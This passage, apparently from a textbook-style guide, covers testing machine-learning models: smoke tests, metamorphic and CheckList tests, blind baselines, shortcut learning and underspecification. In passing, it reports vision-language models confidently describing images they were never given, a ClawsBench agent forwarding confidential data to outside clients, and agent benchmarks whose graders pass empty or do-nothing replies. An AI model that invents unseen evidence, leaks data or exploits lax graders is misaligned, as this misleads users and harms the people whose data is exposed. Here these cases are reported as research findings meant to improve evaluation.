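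These comparisons are unlikely to reveal code that mixes up numbers from different examples in a batch. Karpathy has encountered this bug several times, and says that networks typically still train well because they learn to ignore the numbers from other examples. To find the bug, one can compute the gradient of a single example's output with respect to all the inputs in the batch. This gradient measures how much each input number affects that output, so it should be zero for every number from the other examples.

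Ben Braiek and Khomh built many such checks into a program and tested it on working training code into which they had inserted known coding bugs, one at a time. They report a recall of 96.4 per cent and a precision of 90 per cent, so the program missed few bugs and about one in ten of its alarms was false. But the networks were small by today's standards. The bugs also came from much the same catalogues and forum posts as the checks, so the program would probably do less well on unfamiliar bugs.

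### Smoke tests

A smoke test checks only that a learning algorithm can train a model and make predictions without crashing. *Smoke testing for machine learning* (Herbold and Haar, 2022) presents 22 of these tests for classification algorithms and 15 for clustering algorithms, which group examples that have no labels. Some tests use ordinary data, and others use valid but awkward data, such as all zeros, examples that all belong to one class, or numbers up to 1.7 × 10³⁰⁸, which is about the largest that computers can store in the usual format.

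Herbold and Haar ran the tests on 72 algorithms from three established libraries and found eleven previously unknown bugs, five in Weka, five in scikit-learn and one in Spark. The test with huge numbers found eight. It sent seven Weka classifiers into endless recursion that used up their memory, and it made a scikit-learn clustering algorithm use so much memory that other programs on the same machine could have crashed. The test with only one class crashed two scikit-learn classifiers, and the test with zeros crashed another.

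Six of the bugs might have gone unnoticed if Herbold and Haar had used only the default settings. They could not try every combination of settings, because scikit-learn's neural network classifier alone had more than 45 million. They instead changed one setting at a time and left the others at their defaults, which reduced this to 33.

Only four of the 22 classification tests found any bugs. One that found none, which used a very large number of categories, took 79 of the 93 hours of computing, so Herbold and Haar suggest dropping it. Spark's developers declined to fix their bug, and developers often responded that few users would ever have data like that in the tests. Herbold and Haar reply that an attacker could supply it. A more basic limitation is that the tests don't check the predictions, so an algorithm that returns nonsense without crashing will pass.

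### Impossible and implausible predictions

Some limits on predictions follow from what the output means. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive classes must add up to 1, apart from rounding. Ben Braiek and Khomh check both conditions. A violation often means the developers left out the softmax, the final step that turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities.

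A model can also exceed a limit when its code has no bug. For example, a model that calculates the price of a flat as 3,000 euros per square metre minus 50,000 euros gives −5,000 euros for a flat of 15 square metres. Some systems replace negative prices with zero, which is within the limit but no more sensible, so the check should run before any such correction.

Other limits apply to several predictions at once. If a skin model has separate outputs for "malignant" and for "melanoma", which is one kind of malignant lesion, melanoma must never have the higher probability. A monotonic relation requires the prediction to move in one direction as an input rises. For example, a flat's predicted price shouldn't fall when its floor area grows and nothing else changes. Developers have to check that the relation holds. Demand for electricity, for instance, may fall as the weather gets warmer and then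 rise again as people turn on their air conditioning.

Counting the predicted labels can show that a classifier always predicts the same class. Ben Braiek and Khomh cite forum posts by programmers who had applied softmax to a classifier with only one output. For each class, softmax divides eᵃ, where a is the raw score for that class, by the sum of eᵃ over all classes. With one output this is eᵃ/eᵃ, which is always 1, so the classifier gives every input the same label. If that label is "benign" and most lesions are benign, the accuracy will be high, and someone who looks only at accuracy could miss the fault.

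The predictions should also match the base rate, the proportion of examples that have a given label. Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's practices, explains that this holds for simple models such as logistic regression if training has converged without regularisation, and holds approximately otherwise. At the lowest loss, adjusting the model's constant brings no further improvement, and for logistic regression this means that

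Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for training example i and yᵢ is 1 or 0 according to its label. If 1,000 of 10,000 lesions in the training data are malignant, the 10,000 predicted probabilities must add up to 1,000. The same is true within any group that a yes-or-no input marks out, such as the records from one clinic. On new patients a mismatch has two possible explanations, because the clinic may have started to receive more suspicious cases.

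A model's average predicted probability can match the base rate even when the model gives every example the same label. Suppose the photographs reveal little about malignancy, and a sound model gives each lesion a probability of malignancy between 0.05 and 0.3, with an average of 0.1. At a cut-off of 0.5, it will label them all benign. The developers should look at the probabilities before they conclude that the classifier has collapsed.

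Most of these limits have to come from someone who knows the subject, and that person can be wrong. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe programmers who ended their networks with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, although some of the correct outputs were negative. Even the rule that prices can't be negative has exceptions, since wholesale electricity prices sometimes fall below zero.

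Limits based on typical data can reject real but rare cases. A program that measures fetal heads and rejects any result outside the normal range for the stage of pregnancy would discard measurements of unusually small or large heads, which are among the ones doctors most need to see. Separate rules for impossible and unusual values are safer. The program can stop when it gets a negative head circumference, but it should send an unusually small one to a doctor unchanged.

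### Comparing related inputs

A metamorphic test compares a program's outputs on related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any of them. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 0.4 can still check that a calculator gives the same result for sin(0.4) and sin(π − 0.4). This is useful in machine learning because labels are expensive. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made the idea part of CheckList, a method for testing language software.

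CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test, which isn't metamorphic, is a set of simple labelled examples that target one ability, such as understanding "not". An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't change the prediction, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect has a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message shouldn't make its predicted sentiment more positive.

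Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services that rate the sentiment of a text. The table gives some of the services' failure rates, in per cent.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" before a negative word | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 |
| Negative expectation, then "but it wasn't" | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Different location | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
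| Random web address or user name added | Invariance | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 |
| Negative phrase added | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |

These figures date from November 2019 and are now of historical interest, but the comparison with ordinary test scores is still instructive. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which correctly classified 91.5 and 93.9 per cent, respectively, of held-out film review sentences containing a negation. When a few neutral words separated the negation from the word it applied to, the models failed 74.0 and 30.2 per cent of the time. Many of the held-out sentences presumably contain other words that reveal the sentiment.

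CheckList also helped people think of more tests. Eighteen practitioners spent two hours testing a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, those with a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had templates for writing examples found 6.2. Each group had only six people, but a separate rater who had not written any tests gave the bugs almost the same total severity as the practitioners did.

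*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) used 36 metamorphic relations to test GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which newer models have since overtaken. The outputs violated the expected relation in 18 per cent of 549,548 groups of related inputs. The rate was 14 per cent for GPT-4, and it ranged from 0 to 80 per cent across individual relations.

These rates can include false alarms, because a change in wording can also change the right answer. For example, a supposed synonym may have a slightly different meaning in context. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the software behind the experiments, reports a manual check of 937 violations, of which between 0 and 70 per cent were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task. If a relation has a failure rate of 20 per cent and 70 per cent of its violations are false alarms, the true rate is 6 per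 cent. Language models can also give different answers to an identical prompt when their settings allow randomness, so testers should first measure how often repeating the same prompt changes the answer.

Developers still can't tell from a genuine violation what to repair. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview of the same project, points out that developers can trace a failed test of ordinary software to a particular piece of code, whereas the cause of a metamorphic violation may lie in a model's billions of parameters.

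### When an invariance test looks for a shortcut

Whether an invariance test is a sanity test depends on what it changes. Suppose the developers run the same skin photograph through the live system twice, each time in a batch with different photographs. The prediction should stay the same whatever rule the model has learned. If the prediction changes, the developers may have left the network in training mode, where some networks adjust each example using averages over the whole batch.

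Replacing the grass behind a cow with sand gives a test of the same form, but the edited pictures are OOD examples. Like the beach photographs, they can reveal a shortcut in a system that has no bug. The results of most CheckList tests, including some that Ribeiro and colleagues call "sanity checks", also depend on what the model has learned.

A model that detects duplicate questions should give the same answer when the two questions are swapped, because if A duplicates B, then B duplicates A. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped the questions, BERT changed its answer 4.4 per cent of the time and RoBERTa 2.2 per cent. At least one of the two answers must be wrong, but this logical inconsistency is hard to classify because it could come from a bug or from what the model learned. The tests with names are easier to interpret. When they changed a name in only one of the questions, which should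 make the questions different, BERT failed to treat them as different 35.1 per cent of the time and RoBERTa 30.1 per cent. They took this as a sign that the models relied too heavily on names.

The pattern of a model's errors can identify the cue it relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a model that answers questions about short texts sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. When the right answer was the woman, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1 per cent of the time. When the right answer was the man, it was wrong only 3.2 per cent of the time. For "secretary" the pattern reversed, with error rates of 4.0 per cent when the right answer was the woman and 60.5 per cent when it was the man. The errors depended on the combination of sex and occupation, and the obvious explanation is that the model had learned a stereotype. A preprocessing bug that deleted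 the word "not" could also cause many errors, but it wouldn't explain this pattern. Later test sets use paired edits like these to target one specific cue.

### Checks before export

Exporting a model means moving it from training to the system that serves users. Zinkevich's ninth rule is to run sanity checks just before export, in particular to check that the model performs reasonably on held-out data. Under the same rule, a team with lingering doubts about the data shouldn't export the model. This matters because a problem in an unexported model requires an e-mail alert, while the same problem in a live model may mean calling an engineer at once.

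Zinkevich reports that many teams check the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a bug divides every predicted probability by ten, even though a lesion with a 60 per cent risk would then get a prediction of 6 per cent. Comparing the average prediction with the base rate would catch this bug. Zinkevich also wants the model to give the same scores in the training and serving environments, which extends the parity test from inputs to outputs.

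A model can pass all of these checks and still depend on data that are going out of date. Zinkevich describes a table in Google Play that had not been updated for six months. The system had continued to work reasonably well, but refreshing the table raised the install rate by 2 per cent. To catch such faults, he recommends tracking statistics of the data and occasionally inspecting them by hand.

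## Tests that remove the information a task needs

In a blind baseline, the tester withholds something the task should require, such as the X-ray in a question about an X-ray, then compares the model's score with chance and with its score on the complete questions. Like the shuffled-label check, this test takes little work, and the expected score is chance. A higher score usually comes from clues to the answer in the rest of the input, not from a bug. A model could learn to use those clues as a shortcut.

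The tester can either train a new model on the reduced input, to measure how well a model can do with only the remaining clues, or take a finished model and remove the input only at test time. The second version can be very cheap. *GroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both pictures and text, ran it on three models and 19 objects for $1.06.

### Reading the two gaps

Suppose each question comes with a photograph and four answer options. A model scores 70 per cent with the photographs and 55 per cent without them, while random guessing would average 25 per cent.

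The 30 points between chance and the blind score come from the text. If the model can work out the answer to a share k of the questions from the text and guesses the rest, then

k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.55,

so k is 0.4. The text alone settles 40 per cent of the questions, and the model gets another 15 per cent right by luck. This is a simplification, because many clues only rule out an option or two.

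As with the mostly benign skin lesions, a model may beat random guessing by always giving the most common answer. *GroundBench* left one group of objects out of its blind test because the most common answer was right for all of them, so removing the picture could not have shown whether a model used it.

The 15 points between the blind score and the full score are the net benefit of the photographs. Let G be the share of questions that the model gets right only with the photograph, and L the share that it gets right only without it. Then

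G − L = 0.15.

G could be 0.15 with no losses, or as high as 0.45 with L at 0.30. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of AI judges that look for errors in agents' work, reports losses separately for this reason. The photograph affects whether the answer is right on at least 15 per cent of the questions. The model may use the photograph on many more, including questions where the text would have been enough. The scores therefore don't show that the model gets 55 of its 70 points without using the photograph.

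If the two scores are equal, the tester should first check that the photographs reached the model at all.

### Sentences without their premises

In natural language inference, a model decides whether a hypothesis is true, possibly true or false given a premise. To build SNLI, a large data set for this task, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each photo caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers' habits revealed many of the labels. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" suggested a false hypothesis, and so did "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. A simple classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs in the hypothesis was right 67.0 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label.

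Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from ten data sets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to the label.

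Gururangan and colleagues also split the SNLI test questions by whether the blind classifier got them right. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4 per cent on the questions the blind classifier got right and 72.7 per cent on those it got wrong. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. But the questions the blind classifier got wrong may be harder for other reasons, and 72.7 per cent is still more than twice what guessing would score.

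In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a test in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements links them. BERT reached 77 per cent in its best run, close to the 80 per cent that untrained people scored. Given only the two statements, without the claim or the reason, its best run still reached 71 per cent. One clue to the right answer was the word "not". It appeared in only one of the two statements in 64 per cent of the questions, and choosing that statement was right in 61 per cent of those cases.

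Niven and Kao attributed the remaining six points to clues in the reasons and claims, because adding the reasons raised the best score by four points and adding the claims raised it by two. This is weak evidence, because the gains add up to six only for the best of 20 runs, and the median score fell when they added either part.

In a much stronger experiment, they next added a copy of each question with the claim negated, which made the other linking statement the right one. Every word in the statements then occurred equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT, trained on the original questions, averaged 50 per cent and scored 53 per cent at best.

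### Questions about missing images

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models medical questions from two journals, NEJM and JAMA, with and without the accompanying images. Each question also included a short description of the case. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
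|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

A doctor could also answer some of these questions from the description alone, so a high score without the images does not necessarily mean that a model is using shortcuts. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image, and whose text contained no clues that the clinicians could see. GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent on these with the images and 37.7 per cent without. Without the images, it answered 66 questions correctly, compared with about 35 expected from guessing among five options.

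GPT-4o scored 3.4 per cent without the images, far below chance, because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a missing image, but plain accuracy counts it as an error. Refusals may also explain part of GPT-4o's 30-point fall on the full NEJM set, which a reader could mistake for evidence that it made better use of the images. Testers should count refusals separately.

Other models answer as if they had seen the missing image. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without any images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered more than 60 per cent of the questions on average without mentioning the missing image or expressing doubt. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate and 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 named kidney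 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle. When Asadi and colleagues added a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models.

These models now have successors, but the behaviour isn't limited to a few products. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 samples and found the behaviour at rates between 57.3 and 75.0 per cent. The behaviour also makes sanity testing harder. If a bug drops the images from a benchmark run, the model may answer confidently and get a plausible score, instead of the run producing an error.

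Asadi and colleagues estimated what that score might be by running four models on six benchmarks with and without images. Without images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. This ratio is easy to misread because guessing alone keeps it well above zero. In the four-option example, a model that depended entirely on the photographs would still keep 25/70, or 36 per cent, of its score. One of the six benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, on which a model that scored 70 per cent with images would keep 71 per cent of that score by guessing.

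The prompt also affects the blind score. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models work differently when they assume an image is present, though they did not examine the models' internals. Testers who ask for a guess may underestimate how many questions can be answered from the text alone.

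The result also depends on how the image is removed. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added "unknown" to the answer options. Gemma-12B never chose it when there was no image, but chose it 78 per cent of the time when heavy noise covered the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained a model to recognise missing evidence. The model stopped describing blank images, but it still sometimes answered when given a genuine image of the right kind from another question, and it refused some valid images. A test that used only blank images would have missed both of these errors.

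### Finding and removing the giveaway questions

A finished model may not have learned all the clues in a benchmark, so its blind score can underestimate how well the questions can be answered without the missing information. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that could not process images on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every large image model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The small model had the advantage of being trained on the benchmark's own training questions, but its success still shows that a high score on the benchmark doesn't establish that a system reads X-rays well.

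*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends a similar check before a benchmark is released. The designers split the test questions into several parts and remove the images. They train a model on all but one part, score it on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. Every question then has a score for how easily a model can answer it using patterns learned from the other questions.

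Designers can then rewrite or remove questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent.

Many of these questions are removed because a model guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, of the questions, so the procedure would discard nearly half of a benchmark that had no clues. The and remaining questions are those that every model answered wrongly without the image. A model that gives the same answer with the image will be wrong again, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say that the new scores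 are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. Even that comparison could be unfair, because some models caused more questions to be discarded than others.

Writing the questions from the image avoids this selection. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions written this way, and the accuracy of the openly available models it tested fell sharply without the images.

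### What the full model uses

Blind scores alone can't show whether a model relies on the clues when it has the complete input. On the argument test, BERT's best scores were 71 per cent blind and 77 per cent with the full input, and balancing the clues reduced its full-input score to chance. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) found that RoBERTa had a similar blind score of 70 per cent on SNLI, but that the full model did use the context.

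They chose examples that a simple model or a blind one had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise but not the hypothesis so that a different label became right. In one example, the premise changed from a girl walking an ox through a green field to her riding it through the Sahara. The hypothesis that she was riding an ox in a desert therefore changed from false to true. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong.

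RoBERTa was right on about 73 per cent of the 300 edited SNLI examples, compared with 16 per cent for a simple word-counting model that saw both sentences. RoBERTa did worst when the right label changed from "possibly true" to "true", at 42 per cent, so it didn't always follow the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high blind score warns that a model might be ignoring the context but doesn't prove it. The argument test had only 1,210 training examples and SNLI had about 550,000, which may help explain why the two models behaved differently, but neither experiment tested this.

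Gu and colleagues ran a comparable test with 40 medical questions. They kept the text of each question but replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent, and they took this as a sign that the model relied on learned pairings of images and answers. But if GPT-5 had ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, it would have scored at most 16.7 per cent, so it must have used the images in at least a third of the questions. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall may also be because the new images were harder.

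A simpler version swaps images between questions and counts how often the answer changes. *PSF-Med* (2026) did this with scans from different patients, and also measured how often models gave the same answer with and without the real scan. MedGemma-27B did so 84 to 89 per cent of the time. This suggests the model may be ignoring the scan, but some agreement is expected because the text and the scan may both support the same answer. A more informative test uses images that make a different answer correct.

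These tests don't show where the blind score came from. The model may have used clues in the wording, learned which answer is usually right, or been trained on the published questions. The last is a real possibility for the benchmarks Asadi and colleagues used, since Gemini 3 Pro's blind scores on two of them rose when the prompt named the benchmark.

Gu and colleagues tried to separate some of these explanations with their 175 questions. When they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's blind score fell from 37.7 per cent to 20.0 per cent, which is chance, while its score with images rose to 90.9 per cent. It had evidently been using the original set of options. Memory could still explain this result, because many of the questions were little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and GPT-5 may have needed the original options to recognise them. Shuffling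 the options lowered its blind score by 5.7 points, which could mean that it had memorised their order. But with images, the same shuffle raised its score by 4.6 points, which Gu and colleagues regard as probable noise.

The following tests would separate the explanations more clearly.

| Explanation | Further test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The full model ignores the image | Use an image that makes another option right | The answer stays the same |
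| The model remembers the questions | Write new questions of the same kind and keep them private | The blind score is much lower on the new questions |
| The wording contains clues | Balance the clues between right and wrong answers | The blind score falls to chance |
| The model knows the usual answer | Ask about exceptions, such as an unripe banana's colour | The blind model gives the usual answer and is wrong |

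A data set can still contain clues to the label when a blind model, which sees only part of the input, scores at chance. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) hid a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Only the two words together revealed the label, so a model that saw both sentences could score 100 per cent without understanding them, while blind models could not beat chance.

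### Agents that do nothing

The simplest blind baseline for an AI agent, which carries out tasks by using software tools, is an agent that ignores its instructions and does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, applied this baseline to τ-bench, in which agents handle requests from the customers of an airline or a shop. In 38 per cent of the airline tasks, the agent can't do what the customer wants, for example because the ticket is non-refundable, so it passes by leaving the airline's records unchanged. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore scored 38 per cent, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35 per cent. The do-nothing agent passed 6 per cent of the shop tasks.

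Leaving the records alone is the right outcome in these tasks, but the test doesn't distinguish an agent that looked up the fare rules and refused from one that never read the request. The overall score is also hard to interpret. Out of 100 tasks, an agent could reach 35 per cent by completing 31 of the 62 possible ones and refusing only 4 of the 38 impossible ones. It would be far more capable than the empty agent but also far more likely to break the airline's rules. Reporting separate scores for the possible and impossible tasks would show both differences.

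Zhu and colleagues found a similar fault in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Some of its questions have no answer, and the language model that grades the replies marked an empty one as correct. Zhu and colleagues also describe a baseline that prints the entire database. It passes a few τ-bench tasks because their grader only checks whether the reply contains the right text.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks in which the agent should act with tasks in which it should not. If an agent gets credit only for passing both halves of a pair, never acting and always acting both score zero. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) examines whether the information an agent gathered supported its success. An agent that opens the fare rules and then guesses correctly would pass a test that checks only the outcome, just as a model given an X-ray can answer from the text alone.

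An agent that does nothing also gets a perfect score on any safety measure that counts only harmful actions. In *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, agents without added instructions on using their tools took unsafe actions in 0 to 5.5 per cent of cases. Most of them had failed to find the tools, and many gave up within three steps. The only agent with a rate above zero, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex software, forwarded confidential data to outside clients. A low rate of harm is therefore informative only alongside the agent's success rate and the scores of an agent that does nothing.

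## How a change in the data exposes a shortcut

Testers can check whether a model relies on a clue in its data by changing how often the clue agrees with the right answer and seeing whether the model's accuracy changes.

### Aligned and conflicting examples

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from sheep, and in its training photographs most of the cows stand on grass and most of the sheep on bare rock. A photograph is aligned with the background shortcut if the background points to the right answer, as with a cow on grass. It is conflicting if the background points to the wrong answer, as with a cow on rock. If a share p of the test photographs are aligned, then

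accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c,

where a is the model's accuracy on the aligned photographs and c is its accuracy on the conflicting ones. The table applies this to three imaginary models, with all accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Aligned (a) | Conflicting (c) | p = 0.95 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | 100 | 0 | 95 | 50 | 5 |
| Uses only the animal's shape | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
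| Uses both | 98 | 60 | 96.1 | 79 | 61.9 |

If 95 per cent of the training photographs are aligned, about 95 per cent of an ordinary test set will be too. The shape model scores lowest on that test, so a developer who picked the model with the highest score would reject the only one without a shortcut. When only half the test photographs are aligned (p = 0.5), the shape model scores highest. A smaller change might not be enough to put it first, because it overtakes the mixed model only when p falls below 30/38, or about 0.79.

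The formula also implies that accuracy falls by a tenth of a − c when p falls by 0.1. That is 3.8 points for the mixed model and zero for the shape model. Testers who can label each photograph as aligned or conflicting don't need to vary p, because they can report a and c separately.

All this assumes that a and c stay the same from one test set to the next. If the new photographs are also blurrier, the shape model might get only 80 per cent right on both kinds, and its score would fall by ten points although it has no shortcut. Comparing aligned and conflicting photographs within the new set helps to avoid mistaking this fall for evidence of a shortcut, because both kinds are blurry.

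In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) ran experiments that illustrate both the formula and the problem with its assumption. They trained six networks to tell men from women in photographs of faces. In one experiment, men and women had different hair colours in the training set, and the test set reversed the pairing, so p went from 1 to 0. Average accuracy fell from 99.1 to 28.3 per cent. A network that used only hair colour would have scored zero, so the networks had learned something else as well, but hair colour usually outweighed it. The network with the highest in-distribution score had the second-lowest score on the reversed set.

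In another experiment, the training set contained only people with blond or black hair, with equal numbers of men and women for each colour, and the test set contained only people with brown or grey hair. Hair colour carried no information about sex in training, but average accuracy fell from 97.9 to 87.8 per cent. Hu and colleagues suspect that the networks used hair colour anyway. A ten-point drop therefore isn't enough to establish that the training data contained a spurious correlation.

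### Why training favours the easier cue

Models learn shortcuts partly because shortcuts improve their scores. In the table, the mixed model beats the shape model on data like the training data, so training that minimises errors on those data will favour the mixed model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, which may depend on information that isn't in the picture. A model that ignored them would do worse on the training data and on any test set with the same marks.

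This doesn't explain the stars and moons, where location was no better a cue than shape. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks learn whichever solution is easiest. Which solution is easiest depends on the network's design, its training data, the loss function and the method that adjusts the weights. The usual method tends to find simple functions, and a high learning rate strengthens the bias toward simple patterns that many examples share.

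With cross-entropy loss and two classes, each example pushes the network's raw score towards the right answer with a strength of 1 − q, where q is the probability the network already assigns to that answer. At the start of training, q is about 0.5. Once the network has learned to use the background, q might be 0.99 for a cow on grass, so the push falls from about 0.5 to 0.01. The photograph then does almost nothing to make the network learn the cow's shape.

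Only the few conflicting photographs still affect training strongly, and a large network may be able to memorise them instead of learning a better rule. The stars and moons data had no conflicting images. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar effect in animals, called blocking. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn that a new cue predicts food equally well.

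Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help much. Ten times as many photographs from the same farms would leave p at 0.95.

### Models with equal scores

Two models with the same in-distribution score can depend on a shortcut to different degrees. For example, a model with a = 97 and c = 79 scores 96.1 per cent at p = 0.95, the same as the mixed model in the table. At p = 0.5, it scores 88 per cent, while the mixed model scores 79. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same in-distribution score.

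A standard model of an epidemic illustrates the idea. Early on, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infected. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so early case counts can't distinguish these two epidemics. But at the peak, about 30 per cent of the population is infected in the first and less than 5 per cent in the second.

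To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random parts of training. They then ran "stress tests", which check behaviour that an ordinary test doesn't cover. Some used ImageNet pictures with strong artificial corruptions, and one used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

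| Test | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across the 50 models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

Accuracy varied between models more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a model's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. The increase in variation was much smaller on ObjectNet. Pairs of models disagreed on 51 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures and 25 per cent of ordinary pictures of the same objects, but models that are usually wrong have more ways to disagree because they can give different wrong answers.

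These results show that chance affects robustness, but not that it affects any particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues provide better evidence of that in an experiment with the language model BERT. They trained five copies of BERT from scratch, then trained each copy further 20 separate times for each task, which gave 100 models per task. In one task, the models had to decide which of two people a pronoun referred to, and all 100 were right between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent of the time.

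The testers then used sentences that mentioned a profession and measured how much the pronoun's gender affected each model's choice. They compared this effect with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation was 0.26 for one model and 0.51 for another, so some models relied on the stereotype much more than others with nearly the same test score. On a task of judging how similar two sentences were, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

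The medical results support the same conclusion, though the samples were smaller. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on 287 images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set. For ten copies of a skin model, most of the extra variation within skin types could have been due to chance.

An OOD test should therefore use the exact model that people will deploy. If the developers retrain it, even on the same data with the same code, they need to test it again.

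### The pneumonia study

The formula is most useful when testers already suspect a particular cue and can build a test set around it. If they don't suspect one, they can collect test data from a new source, such as another hospital, device, period or population. They hope that any shortcut the model has learned will match the right answer less often there.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396, and the Indiana University network 3,807. Only 1.2 per cent of the X-rays from NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, where most of the images came from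 inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department.

Zech and colleagues trained one network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each network's AUC on images from outside the training set.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
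| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

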